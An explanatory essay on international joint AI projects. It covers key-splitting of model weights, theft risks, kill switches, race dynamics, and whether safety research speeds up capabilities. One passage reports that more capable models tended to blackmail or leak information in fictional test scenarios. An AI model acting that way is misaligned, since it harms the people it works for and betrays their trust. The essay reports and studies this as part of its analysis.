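Two points determine a line, so the first two holders can find the slope by subtracting their shares, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the share at x = 1 to get the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair of holders gets the same answer.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11, so the secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, 4 with a slope of 6, or 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely however much computing power the holder has.

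In Intelsat for AGI, the two-thirds threshold would be six of the nine founders. The dealer would use a polynomial of degree five and a very large prime number in place of 11. Any six founders could recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it. Any four could block decryption by refusing, because only five would remain. The United States alone could neither decrypt the weights nor stop the others from doing so.

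The United States might object that six of the other eight founders could unlock the model without it. To prevent this, the dealer could first split the key into two parts, each useless without the other. The United States would hold one part, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five could recover it. Decryption would still take six founders, but the United States would have to be among them.

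Splitting the weights matters because the voting rules alone may not restrain the United States. It would hold 52% of the equity and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, including the release of weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% on offer to later members, and only the remaining equity counted, the American share of the vote would be 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The founders' agreement would then be the only check, but the note's draft treaty does not require it and has no clause on splitting the weights.

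Key-splitting also makes theft from storage much harder. Suppose a thief has the encrypted file and, as in the earlier example, a 2% chance of stealing any one founder's share in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least six of the nine shares is about five in a billion. A flaw in software that all nine founders use would invalidate that figure, so they should store their shares on different systems. They also need protected backups, because an attacker who destroyed four shares could lock everyone out of the stored model.

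### When the model is running

The weights are easier to steal while the project is using the model. Chips need decrypted weights to run it, so the founders must release the key to at least one data centre. Whoever controls the machines there may be able to copy the decrypted weights, and the founders cannot undo this by withholding their shares of the key afterwards.

Forethought's plan would put half of the computing capacity in the United States, even though splitting the capacity is meant to restrain that country. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres but could not erase copies of a model already taken elsewhere. Spreading the data centres across founding states makes it harder for one government to seize them all, but creates more sites to defend. Belfield prefers clusters in one country partly because a distributed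 system would have weaker information security.

Protected hardware can narrow this gap. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's own administrators cannot normally read. They can also produce a signed statement of which software they are running, which is called attestation. The founders could set their systems to release the key only after receiving such a statement from a genuine chip running software they had approved. This would make the weights much harder for a corrupt administrator or an intruder on the network to copy.

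Belfield describes a related control for training, in which chips start a large run only after all parties have approved it cryptographically. This would extend joint control from the stored file to the computation, but it would also let any one party stop the work. He expects such features to take time to develop and to arrive in later generations of chips.

The hardware still has to be in some country's territory. The host government can spend years examining the chips for flaws and can put pressure on the company that made them. The other founders must trust that company's signatures, and the leading designer of AI chips, Nvidia, is American. Sealed hardware also doesn't prevent distillation or stop departing researchers from taking training methods with them.

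## Would pooling speed up AI, and would a safety-only mandate prevent it?

Even if none of its models were ever stolen or leaked, a joint project could still add to the danger by bringing powerful AI sooner. Much depends on whether other developers stop training frontier models. If they do, the project can go slowly, but otherwise it becomes one more competitor.

### Going faster in order to pause later

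The "Intelsat for AGI" plan would deliberately speed up AI. In Forethought's note, MacAskill proposes that the project fund training runs that are, for example, 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. Governments could help by promising to buy chips years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental restrictions. MacAskill concedes this would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in exchange for more control over its development, "including the ability to stop and start". A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing its lead, and he thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable.

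Pooling could speed up AI substantially. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. If cost is a fair guide to size, a training run three times larger than the trend comes 10 or 11 months early, and one ten times larger comes about 22 months early. This matters for safety because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if progress goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

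*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. With m times the computing power, the period would last about 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√m) months, which is 12.5 months for three times the power and 8 months for ten times.

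The project would then have to pause for five to ten months just to make up for the time it had taken away. In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens, so swapping early months for a later pause adds none. MacAskill's trade helps only if researchers learn more from a month with strong models than from a month with weak ones. That is plausible, because they would be studying the systems they fear.

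The project would also have to use its power to pause. Its members would have invested in return for a share of the profits, which would give them a reason to keep going. If rivals were four months behind, a six-month pause would let them overtake the project.

### One more competitor

Gan also calculates how the number of competitors affects their speed. The labs in the model race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

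Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The requirement rises with N because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Developers in the model | Fall in hazard a lab requires for a month's delay | Length of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
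|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

The sizes of the results deserve little trust, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at that pace. Their direction is more robust, though not completely. If each extra lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

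*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have strong AI researchers and industries but cannot sustain frontier development alone. The partnership would try to reach the frontier and then keep up with it or pass it. American and Chinese developers would carry on as before, so the plan would add a competitor.

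The plan's defenders can reply that a public project would behave better than a company. It would have no shareholders pressing for quick profits, and Abecassis and colleagues hope that its commitment to responsible development would spread, because rival labs would have to compete for the researchers it attracts. But in Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. A better reply is that a project that starts behind puts less pressure on the leaders. By Gan's formula, a lab one year behind three evenly matched rivals has about a 12% chance of winning the prize, compared with 25% if it were level with them. Gan models the labs of a single country, so these results apply only loosely to an international project.

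The Blueprint says little about security. It has no section on protecting models, although it mentions training "the largest and most secure models" and takes national security risks into account when deciding how closely each country takes part. It leaves the founders to choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and assumes licensing for illustration. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues count wider diffusion as a benefit. They reason that a single state can easily withhold its technology, but that a group of states with different interests would find it hard to keep doing so. Critics of pooling make the same prediction but consider wider diffusion a drawback.

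The Blueprint's research strategy could also speed up the partnership's rivals. By the Blueprint's figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The partnership would therefore rely on new algorithms instead of trying to match that scale, and would share jointly developed trade secrets among its members. Someone could easily take an algorithm to another lab, and a lab with far more chips could gain more from it than the partnership would.

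Openness might slow the race if everyone practised it. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This does not clearly support EFAI's promise of open science, because the result fails if labs publish late or keep some research private, and it leaves out foreign rivals. If EFAI published while others did not, its competitors would have its findings as well as their own.

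### A monopoly depends on a ban

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose reducing the number of competitors to one. Only one highly secure institution in the world would be allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. It would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones. Then it would extend their abilities slowly, stopping whenever it could not prove the next step safe. With N = 1, Gan's formula reduces to r, so a sole developer would go as slowly as labs under a common rule.

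The case for MAGIC depends on its global moratorium. Signatory states would order cloud companies to refuse large training runs, check one another's compliance and restrict exports of AI chips to states that stayed out. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this and what rules would enforce it. Without the moratorium, a developer that stops to prove each step safe would fall behind. If one major power stayed out, MAGIC would be racing a rival developer instead of working cautiously alone.

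No existing agreement comes close to preventing a speedup. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan reports that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

A ban would also become harder to enforce as training methods improved. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations, a dangerous model needs eight times as many, and better methods halve that requirement every year (the factor of eight and the halving are invented). After three years, anyone could train that model without exceeding the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, but it would then cover more and more ordinary users of large computers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that in the long run better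 algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

MAGIC's own research could speed up dangerous AI. One way to make AI safer is to get the same abilities from a smaller opaque model, which leaves less that nobody understands. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a method got out, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with signatory countries.

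### Banning only AI that automates AI research

MacAskill has also proposed a narrower ban in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. It would give a joint project a monopoly only on large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or that can create potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He worries most about automated AI research, because AI that improves AI could very quickly turn a manageable system into an unmanageable one.

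Companies could continue other frontier work, and governments would speed up uses that help society cope. MacAskill's examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policy or finds agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could award grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy such systems, or have the joint project build them. Outsiders would have less reason to race because they could still use many advanced systems.

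His enforcement plan relies on there being only a few companies that can afford such large runs. The project could audit a model's abilities at intervals during training and place supervisors inside the company. He argues that the law need not define the forbidden abilities exactly, just as governments ban financial fraud without listing every form it can take.

The comparison with fraud is weaker than it looks, because the ability to do AI research is hard to separate from skill at programming and mathematics, which companies sell to everyone. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. A ban loose enough to spare the products companies already depend on would therefore allow much of what MacAskill fears. A model that forecasts wars or drafts treaties would probably need strong general reasoning too. MacAskill acknowledges that others might be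 able to retrain a permitted model until it gained a prohibited ability. If so, the joint project would also have to guard against the theft of models it considers helpful.

### What safety researchers would share

A safety-only mandate restricts the purpose of the research but not the abilities of the models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how much danger remains when rivals such as the United States and China do safety research together, considering four risks in four areas of work.

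| Area of work | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing sensitive information | Enabling sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Low if the parties check facts they already share | Possible, such as chip designs or data-centre security | Possible through a hidden flaw that fakes compliance |
| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct route, but states may skew standards |
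| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, though perhaps by little | Possible, but easier to detect on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Unlikely directly | Possible through methods that draw out abilities | Depends on the subject, and high for cyberattacks | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint tests of models |

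Bucknall and colleagues think it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the last two. Verification mostly confirms facts that at least one party already knows, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written descriptions of practices that all parties understand. Shared computers, by contrast, can be used to train a dangerous model as easily as to test a safe one.

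Their example of a capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. The method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful for almost everything else. A project that discovered a method like this would speed up AI while keeping to a safety-only mandate.

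Joint evaluations can also reveal elicitation methods, which testers use to draw out a model's full ability and find out the worst it can do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now come with that instruction built in. A rival that learned such a method in a joint test could use it at once. The test itself may also help anyone trying to build a dangerous ability, because they need a way to measure progress.

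The work that rivals can share most safely is also the work that least needs a large joint project. For example, officials can write a standard for reporting accidents without a shared data centre. Most of the work in a laboratory where researchers from many states run experiments on powerful models would fall in the two riskier rows of the table.

### Nobody has measured the spillovers

The ratings in the table are expert judgements, and recent studies only partly make up for the lack of measurements. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety scores of about 20 models with their general knowledge. One test asks a model to judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Average accuracy across the safe and unsafe records rose strongly with scores on a general knowledge test, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean an identical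 ranking). The share of safe records that models correctly recognised hardly rose, with a correlation of 0.16.

In another comparison, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. The choice of measure therefore matters for a safety-only mandate, because a project that promised to raise average accuracy on the first test might do so by making models more capable in general. But these are correlations across finished models, so they cannot show what any piece of safety research caused.

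Some safety methods reduce what a model can do, which would make a safety-only project less likely to speed up AI. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to a model's training data, appeared to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Safety methods probably differ greatly in how they affect capabilities, so an average would be a poor guide to a particular project.

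Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes spillovers of various sizes instead of estimating them. In the model, a regulator loses little by fixing a rule before knowing how safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. A founding treaty would be such a rule. Gan also notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power much more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. An inspector could therefore confirm that the project used its chips, but would struggle to confirm that it used them only for safety research. None of these studies traces a safety finding into later models to measure how much it improved their capabilities.

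### Sharing the lock without the bomb

Governments have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues say this one was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

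The simplicity condition is the hardest for AI to meet. An engineer can explain why a weapon should need a code without explaining how the weapon works. The same would be true of a standard for reporting accidents or a switch that cuts power to a data centre, but not of human-feedback training, which is part of how developers make the model. Research on a model's inner workings may fall in between, since a general technique reveals less than the results of applying it to a secret model.

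Rendall and colleagues use the same case to argue that states have good reason to share solutions to the alignment problem (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), because no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. They think joint safety research might succeed even if plans for a moratorium or a monopoly fail. The argument is sound for accidents but does not cover deliberate misuse. An aligned model would follow a hostile government's orders more reliably, whereas a permissive action link did not make a Soviet missile more accurate. That government might also deploy a system it had previously distrusted.

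### Safety research without the newest models

The project could reduce these risks by keeping its researchers away from frontier models, but they might then study the wrong dangers. Ho and colleagues propose basing researchers' access on the type of research they do. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from older models or through an interface.

Joint tests by government institutes show how far countries can cooperate on testing methods. The third joint test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which can plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute lists nine participants, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. The subjects included fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).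 The AI Security Institute (2026) reports that the institutes' network, which also includes the United States, has since issued shared guidance on best practice.

The exercise shows that governments can work together even on cybersecurity tests, which are among the more sensitive kinds. But its purpose was to improve the tests, and researchers can do much of that with models that are already public. Finding a new danger before a model's release requires access to the model before then. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Testers who wait for the finished model may therefore find them too late.

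Developers can refuse such access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If an established institute in a friendly country can lose access, a new project with many member states should expect more difficulty. Its members could legally require companies under their jurisdiction to give access, but a project without the United States and China would have little power over most frontier developers.

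Even a project that gained this access would again face the risk of theft. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint tests may require privileged access to models and testing systems, and that a participant could compromise either. Models still in development may also lack the safeguards developers add before release.
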